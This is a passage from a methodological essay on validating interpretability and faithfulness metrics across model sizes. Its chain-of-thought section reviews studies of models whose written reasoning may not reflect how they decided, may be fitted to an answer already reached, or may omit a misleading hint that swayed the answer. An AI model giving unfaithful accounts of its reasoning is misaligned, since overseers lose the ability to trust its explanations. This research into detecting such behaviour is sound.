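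Here too, the shuffle has to keep all occurrences of a word together. A word's part of speech is fairly consistent, so the control should give each word one random tag, as Hewitt and Liang did. Shuffling the tags separately for every occurrence would make the control too hard and the probe look too good.

The baseline also has to repeat any selection used to produce the original score. For sparse probing, researchers can shuffle the concept labels, choose the best feature again, and use its score as the baseline. Choosing the feature on one set of examples and scoring it on another also removes most of the advantage of having more features to choose from.

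Shuffling descriptions among all features may set too low a baseline for auto-interpretability scores. If a feature for court citations gets the description "names of fruit", almost any grader will do badly with it, and even a vague description such as "legal text" will look good by comparison. Swapping descriptions only among features that are active on similar passages would set a higher baseline and test whether a description captures what distinguishes its feature from similar ones.

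## Faithfulness metrics that disagree about model size

A score can be well above chance and still measure something other than what its name suggests. One check is for convergent validity, which requires different metrics of the same property to agree when applied to the same explanations. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett et al., 2020) applies this check to saliency maps, using reliability statistics from psychological testing.

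Most of the metrics they examined are deletion tests like the one for the film review, except that the tester replaces pixels, a few at a time. The tester must choose whether to replace them with an average colour or random noise, and whether to start with the most or the least important. Using a classifier of small colour photographs, Tomsett and colleagues checked whether the same saliency method scored best from image to image, and whether different metrics gave similar scores to the same maps. Agreement was often poor, and the choice of replacement pixels made a considerable difference. They concluded that rankings of saliency methods based on these metrics can be untrustworthy.

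Faithfulness metrics can disagree when a model has redundant evidence. Suppose a classifier can recognize a car from either of two wheels, and a saliency map highlights only one. The map fails a test that deletes the highlighted wheel first, because the classifier can still use the other wheel, but it passes a test that deletes everything else first, because the highlighted wheel is enough. If larger classifiers rely more on redundant evidence, scores on the first test could fall with model size while scores on the second stayed high.

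Yao Rong and colleagues found another cause in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). The shape of the deleted region can itself reveal what was in the picture. Filling the gaps in a way that hides this shape made the rankings from different deletion tests more consistent.

Metrics for written explanations disagree too, including about whether explanations become more or less faithful as models grow.

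### Reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged

Language models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning step by step, a technique called chain of thought. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether this text reflects how a model reaches its answer. They cut a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then measured how often the final answer changed. To compare model sizes, they used a score that takes less compute, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. They count a high share as a sign of unfaithfulness, because a model that would have given the same answer anyway may have written its reasoning to fit a conclusion it had already reached.

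Lanham and colleagues computed this score for models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. On six tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often, so its reasoning counted as the most faithful. It changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven tasks. They suspect that smaller models can't yet use written reasoning, while larger ones often don't need it. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, which fits this explanation.

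The score can miss cases where a model does use its reasoning. For example, a model might correctly add 264 and 964 when asked for the answer alone, but work through the sum and copy the last line when asked to reason. Both answers would be 1,228, even though the second came from the written steps. Inserting a mistake into the steps could reveal that the model relied on them, but comparing the two answers can't. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning written after the fact can still be faithful, and that they have no independent way to observe a model's real reasoning.

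### Agreement and accuracy

The score also depends on accuracy. Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of questions without reasoning and a share *b* with it. It is wrong in at least one condition on at most (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) of the questions. On all the others it is right both times and so gives the same answer. Therefore

share of identical answers ≥ *a* + *b* − 1

If a model's accuracy is *a* in both conditions, its two answers must match on at least 2*a* − 1 of the questions. At 95% accuracy, they must match at least 90% of the time, whatever role the model's reasoning plays.

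The 175-billion-parameter model's results show how much this matters. The early-answering score in the last column is higher when cutting the reasoning short changes the answer more often:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Most answers that could change | Early-answering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 100% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 100% | 0.26 |
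| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 61% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 63% | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 78% | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 34% | 0.07 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 22% | 0.05 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 8% | 0.02 |

Apart from TruthfulQA, the tasks are in order of accuracy without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues justified their score, which takes less computation, partly by noting that it predicts how tasks rank on the tests that take more. But accuracy without reasoning predicts this ranking almost as well, and how tasks rank within one model is only limited evidence that the score can compare models of different sizes.

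The bound gives only the minimum agreement. If a question has four options and the two answers are independent, with wrong answers spread evenly over the other three options, the expected agreement is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/3

This is 25% for a model that guesses, 41% for one that is right 60% of the time, and 90% for one that is right 95% of the time. The score would therefore rise with accuracy even if nothing else linked the two answers.

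A model with 96% accuracy without reasoning doesn't seem to need reasoning on those questions, but it may still follow the steps it writes. The score can't distinguish such a model from an accurate one that disregards its steps.

### Models that favour one letter

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models: Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and a group of FLAN models (77 million to 20 billion). The Pythia models produced a pattern like the original one. Agreement was high in the smallest models, fell to a low point at about 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, and then rose slightly.

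The Pythia models' results on ARC Easy suggest that agreement was high at small sizes because the smallest models mostly repeated the same answer letter regardless of the question. All six models were right about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. Yet the smallest gave the same answer with and without reasoning 99% of the time, while the largest did so 31% of the time. When the researchers listed the options in a different order in the two conditions, agreement was between 23% and 27% for every model.

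Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by asking each question twice without reasoning, with the options in a different order the second time, and recording how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided the original score by this number. Three invented models show what the correction does when there are four options:

| Model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after reordering | Corrected score |
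|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always right | 100% | 25% | 4 |

With the correction, the model that always answers A no longer looks less faithful than the one that guesses. In the real data, the correction removed most of the Pythia trend. Llama 2 became less faithful with size, with or without the correction. The FLAN-T5 models had no clear trend on their own. However, the published ARC Easy figures for three of them are identical, which looks like an error, so this result deserves little weight.

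Across models and tasks, the original score had almost no linear relation to accuracy (R² = 0.025), while the corrected score had a strong one (R² = 0.740). Bentham and colleagues conclude that the rate at which answers change is a doubtful measure of faithfulness. Their correction may have caused part of the increase in R² because, as the table shows, it gives a score of 1 to a model that knows nothing and 4 to one that knows everything, regardless of how either uses its reasoning. But it can't explain the whole increase, because reordering the options between the two conditions, which involves no division, gave an even higher R² of 0.862. The original R² was misleadingly low because the least accurate models habitually favored certain answer letters, which gave them high agreement and hid the relation with accuracy.

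### The remaining trend in Llama 2

We can use the formula for independent answers to check whether accuracy also explains the trend in Llama 2. As with the similarity scores, we rescale agreement so that the expected value becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1. The published accuracies for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models give:

| Task | Same answer, 7B / 13B / 70B | After correcting for accuracy |
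|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 76% / 84% / 91% | 0.43 / 0.42 / 0.41 |
| ARC Challenge | 65% / 69% / 77% | 0.44 / 0.44 / 0.42 |
| OpenBookQA | 61% / 66% / 74% | 0.37 / 0.37 / 0.35 |

The raw scores rise steadily on all three tasks, but the corrected ones barely move. The corrected score is higher for the largest model than for the smallest on HellaSwag and LogiQA, and lower on MMLU and AQuA. TruthfulQA is harder to correct because its questions have different numbers of options. There is little sign that larger Llama 2 models rely less on their reasoning than their accuracy alone would suggest.

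This correction is crude because it treats all questions as equally difficult. A model probably gets the easy ones right in both conditions, so the remaining 0.4 isn't evidence of unfaithful reasoning either. The correction may also remove a real effect, if larger models are more accurate because they can answer without written reasoning.

### Mentioning the word that mattered

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite trend with a different kind of test, using 75 models from 13 families with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. The test was to insert a random adjective or adverb into a question, then check whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word.

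In one example, a passage describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and a model must decide whether the passage entails that the man is outdoors. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning the passage doesn't settle the question. After the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model gave 93.8% to "entailment". Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the word "greyish", so the explanation counts as unfaithful.

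The simplest score is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, but a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it. For their preferred score, *F-AUROC*, they asked instruction-tuned models for explanations of several lengths and compared how often these mentioned influential and uninfluential words. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. All the scores rose with accuracy on the task, and larger models had higher F-AUROC within each model family.

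The correlation depends on how often the inserted words are influential, which probably works against this trend. Suppose explanations mention 60% of influential words and 30% of the others. The correlation is 0.18 if there is one influential word for every ten others, but 0.08 if only 1.4% of the inserted words are influential, as with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on one dataset. If inserted words change larger models' answers less often, those models' correlations should fall even if the explanations mention words at the same rates, so a rise is more convincing.

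F-AUROC avoids this problem but depends on how well a model follows length instructions. A model that always mentions 50% of influential words and 20% of the others scores 0.65. If it could also write shorter explanations that mention 25% and 5%, and longer ones that mention 85% and 50%, it would score 0.73, although its usual explanations would be no better. Siegel and colleagues want the score to reward this flexibility, but larger models may score higher only because they are better at following instructions.

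A more serious concern, which they raise themselves, is that a model could score well by learning only to write plausible explanations, without describing its own decision. This could happen because their questions mostly require common sense, and a competent model may decide them for the same reasons a person would. They warn that the trend may not extend to cases where a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

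### Predicting and changing a model's answers

A faithful explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models predicted the model's answer for a similar patient, once with and once without its explanation of the first answer. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

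(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models in the study scored between 11% and 37%. Scores rose with every increase in size among six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise among Gemma 3 models. The proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of capability.

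Mayne and colleagues also ran a control that any study of this kind could use, replacing a model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the top three Qwen 3 models, this lowered the average score only from 34.2% to 31.2%. Across the five families, the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the original explanations. Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. That may be right, but most of the score still comes from information another model could supply. If the full score rises with model size, the reason could therefore be that larger models state sensible criteria more clearly. A widening gap between the scores for original and substitute explanations would be better evidence of faithfulness.

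Consistency is another possible confound, since nobody can perfectly predict a model whose answers to the same question vary. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B scored nearly the same, at 35.6% and 34.9%. But Mayne and colleagues estimate that even a predictor who knew each model's most likely answers would reach only 77.8% for Qwen and 91.0% for Gemma. Qwen's explanations did better relative to these limits, reaching 46% of its limit compared with 38% for Gemma.

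In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain an answer by editing the question. For example, a model classifies a film review as positive or negative, then makes a minimal edit meant to reverse its verdict. It then classifies the edited review without being told the intended answer. The explanation counts as faithful if the verdict changes.

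They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The odds of a faithful explanation doubled with each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.68 to 2.40). Doubling the odds would raise the share of a model's edits that succeed from one half to two thirds. The interval is probably too narrow, because the ten models come from only two families and appear repeatedly in the analysis. The trend also isn't uniform. On film reviews with the basic prompt, Llama's success rate rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, but only to 82% at 70 billion.

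To succeed, a model must be competent at both editing and classification. A model that labels every review "positive" will fail however good its edits are, because its label never changes. A competent editor can reverse almost any competent classifier's label by replacing "dull" with "engaging", without using any information specific to that classifier. Kalyvas and colleagues could separate self-knowledge from general competence by having each model classify edits that other models wrote. If those edits worked as well as the model's own, the score would measure general competence.

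### Acknowledging a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer, by adding misleading hints to multiple-choice questions. One hint attributes a wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another presents it as the correct answer from a stolen answer key. When a model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted its reasoning as faithful if it acknowledged the hint's influence. Models acknowledged it in 40% to 90% of such cases.

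Young found almost no linear relation between this rate and the logarithm of active parameters (R² = 0.07) and concluded that training methods matter more than size. With so few models, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The result also depends on whether size means active or total parameters, because many of these models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. For the 11 models whose size is public, the published figures give a fairly strong correlation of 0.74 with the logarithm of total parameters (R² = 0.55).

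Accuracy is also a plausible confound. The models' accuracy on questions without hints correlates 0.69 with how often they acknowledge hints, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.91. The mix of hints that influence a model also affects its score. Models acknowledged 79% of influential stolen-key hints but only 36% of influential hints that falsely claimed the model had chosen the same answer before. If two models have the same acknowledgment rate for each type of hint, the one swayed more often by stolen keys will still get a higher overall score.

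The score isn't very reliable either. A Claude model judged 69.7% of the cases faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and other language models judged 82.6% faithful. For hints that cited a professor, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. The rank correlation between the two methods is only 0.67, and Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first, though Young describes the relative rankings as stable.

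### The metrics side by side

| Study | What counts as faithful | Models | Trend as size increases | Likely confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Reasoning changes the answer | One family, 810 million to 175 billion parameters | Most faithful at 13 billion on six of eight tasks | Accuracy, possibly letter habits |
| Bentham and colleagues | The same, corrected for letter habits | Three families, 70 million to 70 billion | Much flatter in Pythia, less faithful in Llama 2 | Accuracy |
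| Siegel and colleagues | Explanation mentions the words that changed the answer | 75 models, 13 families, 500 million to 72 billion | More faithful | Plausible writing, following length instructions |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explanation helps others predict similar answers | 18 models, five families | More faithful in Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, unclear in proprietary models | Clear writing, consistent answers |
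| Young | Reasoning acknowledges an influential hint | 12 models, nine families, 7 to 685 billion in total | None by active parameters, more faithful by total parameters | Accuracy, mix of hints |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | The model's own edit reverses its answer | Ten models, two families, 1 to 72 billion | More faithful | Skill at editing and classification |

### One property or several

The studies might all be measuring one property imperfectly. Each tests in some way whether a text reflects what produced an answer, and their trends may differ because their confounds and model sizes do. Several of the upward trends are steepest among small models. Mayne and colleagues suggest a threshold, and Llama's gains on film reviews nearly stop at 8 billion parameters. Even the original scores of Lanham and colleagues mostly improve up to 13 billion. Perhaps faithfulness improves until a model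 is reasonably competent and then changes little, while the share of unchanged answers keeps rising because accuracy keeps rising too.

Some results also agree across methods. Siegel et al. and Kalyvas et al. both tested Qwen 2.5 models on the sentence task and found that larger models did better. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because general competence would raise both scores.

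Data from Kalyvas and colleagues show that model size can make different measures appear to agree. Besides success rates, they recorded how much of each edit fell on words that people had marked as relevant. Both measures rise with model size, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.78. In another version of the test, the model had to list the words behind its answer before editing. This raised the average overlap with the marked words from 0.40 to 0.46, about as much as two doublings of model size would. Two doublings would also raise the success rate by about 24 percentage points, but the new prompt raised it only from 62% to 63%.

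The alternative is that the metrics measure different properties. Siegel and colleagues distinguish *causal faithfulness*, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where the text correctly describes how the model decided. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because the applicant's income is low, and would do the same without writing anything. If its explanation cites income, and a higher income would change the verdict, the explanation is accurate even though the verdict didn't depend on the written text. Lanham and colleagues' metric would rate this model unfaithful, while Mayne and colleagues' would rate it faithful. If larger models need written reasoning less and also describe their criteria better, we should expect the two metrics to move in opposite directions as model size increases.

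Acknowledging a hint may be a third property. Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately for keywords related to the hints. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%, so its measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on which text one treats as the explanation.

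Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argue that many such tests measure self-consistency (whether a model's outputs fit together) rather than faithfulness, because they never examine the model's internal computation. They also found large differences between the tests' results across models and datasets.

The case for at least two properties seems stronger, because the two metrics would disagree in the loan example even though it involves no measurement error. A direct test would apply two methods for each property to the same models, following Campbell and Fiske. Inserting mistakes and removing the reasoning could measure dependence on the text, while inserted words and predictions by other models could measure the accuracy of the description. If there are two properties, then among models of similar accuracy, methods for the same property should agree more closely than methods for different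 properties.

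## Human judgments, interventions and known mechanisms as criteria

Two metrics can agree because they share a confound, so researchers also need to check a metric against a criterion, such as human performance or the result of an intervention. For questions about scale, the criterion has to separate good explanations from bad ones without relying on assumptions about model size.

### Can people predict what activates a unit?

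*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understand individual units in nine image classifiers. A participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images activates it more, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. If the strongly activating images all show stripes, for example, a zebra is a better choice than a teapot.

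If larger networks have more room to give each concept its own unit, people should find their units easier to understand. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, a 2014 network with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. About 30 people judged each of 767 randomly chosen units.

With real photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, and neither model size nor dataset size improved this. They scored no higher on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet. The classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but participants' scores showed no matching trend. Participants did worse when the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit, and these scores declined somewhat as the classifiers became more accurate.

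This is good evidence against a large benefit from size, at least over this 13-fold range. The study could have missed a small benefit, since the noise in individual units' scores suggests that a difference of less than about four percentage points between two models could be due to chance. The nine models also have different architectures, and the researchers sampled different kinds of layers in some of them. The comparison of dataset sizes holds architecture fixed, but the models trained on 400 million images also learned from captions instead of class labels.

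The task is also about as easy as it could be, because the two new images are among the most extreme for that unit. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme images for two models. Performance dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of activation, and the units that people understood best in the easy version weren't reliably the best in the hard one. Both models share the ResNet-50 architecture, so we don't know whether model size helps people predict a unit's more ordinary responses.

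### Replacing the participants

Human judgments are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task. Their program uses DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look to people. For each new image, it computes the average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call this difference Δ₊ for the image that really does activate the unit more and Δ₋ for the other. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

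*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)))

If the two differences are equal, *p* is 0.5. The *machine interpretability score* is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of images. The researchers fitted only the constant α to human data, using 5% of the units people had judged.

Across individual units, the score correlated 0.80 with human performance, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. The researchers also used the score to predict performance on units that people had not judged before. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on random ones. This is stronger support than the correlation because the researchers made the predictions before collecting the data.

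The average scores of whole models correlated even more closely with human performance, at 0.98, but this figure probably overstates how well the metric works. It seems to include the harder versions of the task, since the paper counts 14 conditions from nine models. Harder images lower both human and machine scores, which would produce a high correlation even if the metric ranked models poorly on the same task.

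### From nine models to 835

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54 in the published plot and −0.5 in the text.

The human check doesn't cover this whole range. A random sample of a few hundred units can represent millions, but the nine models are not a random sample of the 835, and the new predictions covered only two older convolutional networks. In other architectures, the same score may reflect a different level of human understanding. Because the averages span only 0.11, a bias of a few hundredths against newer designs could account for much of the trend. DreamSim could introduce such a bias because it is built from vision networks and may be better at recognizing the patterns that some classifiers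 respond to than the patterns that others respond to. Researchers could test for this by collecting human judgments on perhaps 20 models that span the range of accuracy, then checking whether the gap between human and machine scores changes with accuracy.

Layer type is another possible confound. Units in layer normalization, which many recent models use, score lower on average than units in convolutional layers. Zimmermann and colleagues provide the best evidence that architecture isn't the whole explanation, though from only one network. They followed a ResNet-50 through training and found that its score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then slowly fell as accuracy continued to rise. Its width, depth and layer types stayed the same throughout.

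The score was already well above 0.5 before training began, so 0.5 isn't the right null baseline. Heap and colleagues found much the same for features of random language models. Within a network, wider convolutional and linear layers tended to score higher, as expected from the argument about spare units, whereas more accurate models tended to score lower. Depth could explain some of the width effect, as the researchers note, because later layers are often wider and also tended to score higher. The score could therefore rise or fall with "size", depending on whether models grow in width or mainly become more accurate.

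### Language models as graders

Auto-interpretability scores also need checking against human judgments. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) asked people to rate from 1 to 4 how well descriptions of 81 features fitted passages of text. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings. The correlation was 0.60 for simulation, in which the grader predicts how active the feature is on each token, and 0.59 for detection. Two scores that take less compute had correlations of 0.34 and 0.32. With only 81 features, the confidence interval around 0.69 runs from about 0.55 to 0.79, so we can't tell which of the top three is best.

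*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) scores features without a written description. The grader has to spot the one passage in a set that doesn't activate the feature. Human and language-model scores on this task had a rank correlation of 0.85, though features mostly scored as more interpretable with human graders.

Fuzzing scores may not agree as well with human judgments in other setups. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports a reliability of only about 0.25 for fuzzing scores when researchers rephrase the descriptions. A score with that reliability could correlate at most about 0.5 with any other measure, so Paulo and colleagues must have had a more reliable procedure or a more varied set of features.

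The graders' own size also matters. Paulo and colleagues varied the model that writes the descriptions and the model that scores them, using features from Gemma 2 9B. The table gives median scores:

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B writes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B writes | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| A person writes | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
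| Llama 8B scores | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B scores | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

For comparison, enlarging the autoencoder from 16,000 to 131,000 features raised fuzzing from 0.73 to 0.76 and detection from 0.70 to 0.74. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter scorer with a 70-billion-parameter one therefore mattered at least as much as an eightfold increase in autoencoder size. Fuzzing and detection did not clearly improve with a scorer stronger than Llama 70B, but simulation, a harder task, did.

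Upgrading the grader along with the model under study could easily reverse a trend in scores. Suppose that, with a fixed grader, scores fall by 0.03 when the model under study becomes ten times larger. Upgrading the grader from 8 to 70 billion parameters might add 0.06, and the researcher would then report a rise of 0.03.

Keeping the grader fixed avoids this problem, but the features of a larger model may be too hard for that grader to describe. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring and used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. According to class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (*Automated Interpretability*, 2024), scores rose slowly with the size of the explaining model but fell steeply with the size of the model being explained. OpenAI's summary of the work suggests that later layers may be harder to explain.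 Heap and colleagues found that scores rose with model size in Pythia, but they studied autoencoder features instead of neurons.

### Scoring well without reading the description

A grader's answers may also be predictable from the way researchers build the test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public library of features. In the GPT-2 tests, passages that don't activate the feature had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 for those that do. A rule that only counts marks reached an accuracy of 0.969 when given the number of marks in the non-activating passages. The language-model graders, which could read the descriptions, reached 0.838. A version of the rule that isn't given this number still beat the graders on 500 new GPT-2 features, by 0.902 to 0.844, but the results for a small set of Gemma tests were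 inconclusive.

The graders don't seem to have used this shortcut. Removing it left the tested grader's average score unchanged, and Chen doesn't show that any published ranking is wrong. However, the number of marks differs considerably between models. In the Gemma tests, non-activating passages averaged 19.9 marks and activating ones averaged 9.2. A study of scale should therefore report how well the shortcut works at each model size, particularly if its graders are capable enough to detect the pattern.

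### The fit between grader and model

A more capable model does not always describe another model's activations better. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several language models to describe what activates a given direction inside Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each description by the correlation between the activations it predicts and the real ones. When the directions were whole activation vectors, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.506 at explaining itself, while the 70-billion-parameter version, trained by the same method, scored 0.338. Qwen3-8B, from a different family, scored 0.211. For autoencoder features, the two Llama models scored almost the same, at 0.456 and 0.452.

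Li and colleagues see this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals. But being similar to the model seems to matter more than being the same model, because the slightly older Llama-3-8B scored 0.493, almost as high as the model itself. The larger model also has wider activations, so it needs an extra layer to translate the smaller model's vectors. Training this layer beforehand raised the larger model's score from 0.126 to 0.338, and a better translation might raise it further.

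A scaling study that uses one explainer of this kind could therefore find that interpretability peaks at whatever size matches the explainer. Researchers could test for this by pairing every explainer with every model under study. Similarity between explainer and model accounts for part of the trend if each explainer does best on the model most like itself, but is an unlikely explanation if all the explainers rank the models in the same order.

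### Effects on the model's output

A description may correctly predict when a feature is active but not what the feature does. Bills and colleagues proposed a test for this, called *ablation scoring*. They replace a neuron's activations with the ones predicted from its description and measure how much the model's output changes. They then compare this change with the effect of replacing the activations with their average:

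score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activations)

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the average score 0. The test takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation between predicted and real activations, which they considered a reasonable proxy. But *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even GPT-4's most confident explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

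Paulo and colleagues found a similar mismatch in autoencoder features. They strengthened a feature while Gemma 2 9B wrote a few words, then measured how much easier this made it for another model to guess the feature's description from the text. Any feature becomes easy to recognize if strengthened enough, so they compared features at a fixed overall effect on the model's predictions. These intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. For example, one feature makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Predicting a feature's activation and predicting its effect may be different constructs, so a metric for one can't be validated by success at the other.

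### Necessity and sufficiency

For circuits, researchers more often test whether the model needs the parts they have identified, and whether those parts are enough. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give these formulas for a set of components *S*:

necessity = 1 − (performance without *S*) / (performance of the intact model)

sufficiency = (performance with only *S*) / (performance of the intact model)

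Researchers remove a component by replacing its activations with reference values, such as those from another prompt. If a model scores 90% on a task, 30% without the circuit and 72% with only the circuit, then necessity (the fraction of the original score lost without the circuit) is 0.67, and sufficiency (the fraction kept with only the circuit) is 0.80.

If performance means accuracy, both formulas have a hidden dependence on capability. Consider a task with two possible answers, where a model that has lost all relevant ability still gets 50% by guessing:

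| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 60% | 95% |
| Necessity of a circuit that does all the work | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Sufficiency of a circuit that does nothing | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Circuits would look more necessary and less sufficient as models improved, even if the quality of the explanations stayed the same. Subtracting the guessing rate from every accuracy removes this effect, and both models then have a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

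Larger models may also have more backup pathways, which would make a circuit less necessary even if it normally produces the behaviour, much as redundant evidence can lower scores on deletion tests. Barez and colleagues note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

They recommend comparing each circuit with random sets of components of the same size. This control matters because a large enough set will pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency whatever it contains. The whole network passes both perfectly, but naming it as the circuit explains nothing. Researchers comparing models also have to decide whether "the same size" means the same number of components or the same fraction. For example, ten attention heads are 7% of a model with 144 heads and 1% of a model with 1,024.

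A third measure, *specificity*, is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all behaviours tested, including the target. Suppose removing a circuit lowers performance by 0.4 on the target and by 0.02 on each of the others. Specificity is then 0.83 with four other behaviours and 0.33 with forty. Larger models can do more tasks, so their circuits would look less specific if each model were tested on everything it can do. Using the same list of behaviours for every model avoids this.

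### Steering as a criterion

Steering tests whether someone can use an explanation to control a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. As with Steerling-8B, a language model gives grades from 0 to 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. The grades here are for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the rest, so a lucky choice wouldn't inflate the result.

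Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders weren't competitive. This shows a limit of successful steering as a criterion, since a prompt can control a model without explaining anything about its internals. But failure to steer can reveal a gap that other scores miss, as it did in Steerling-8B.

A meaningful feature can steer poorly if its label is wrong. This could affect results on AxBench, which took its concepts from existing labels of autoencoder features. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features using supervised data, autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. The steering criterion therefore tests the feature, its label and the selection method together.

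The overall score can also rise with model size for reasons unrelated to steering, such as larger models writing better. If the concept grade is 1.5 for both a small and a large model, but the grades for instructions and fluency rise from 1 to 1.8, the harmonic mean rises from 1.13 to 1.69. Comparing each steered model with the same model following a prompt would remove some of the larger model's advantage. AxBench tests only two model sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

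### Mechanisms that researchers built in

The most direct criterion is a network whose mechanism is known. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list or counts how often each token appears, into the weights of a transformer. A faithfulness metric should rate the true program above a false one, and the metric's score should fall steadily as researchers add errors to the description.

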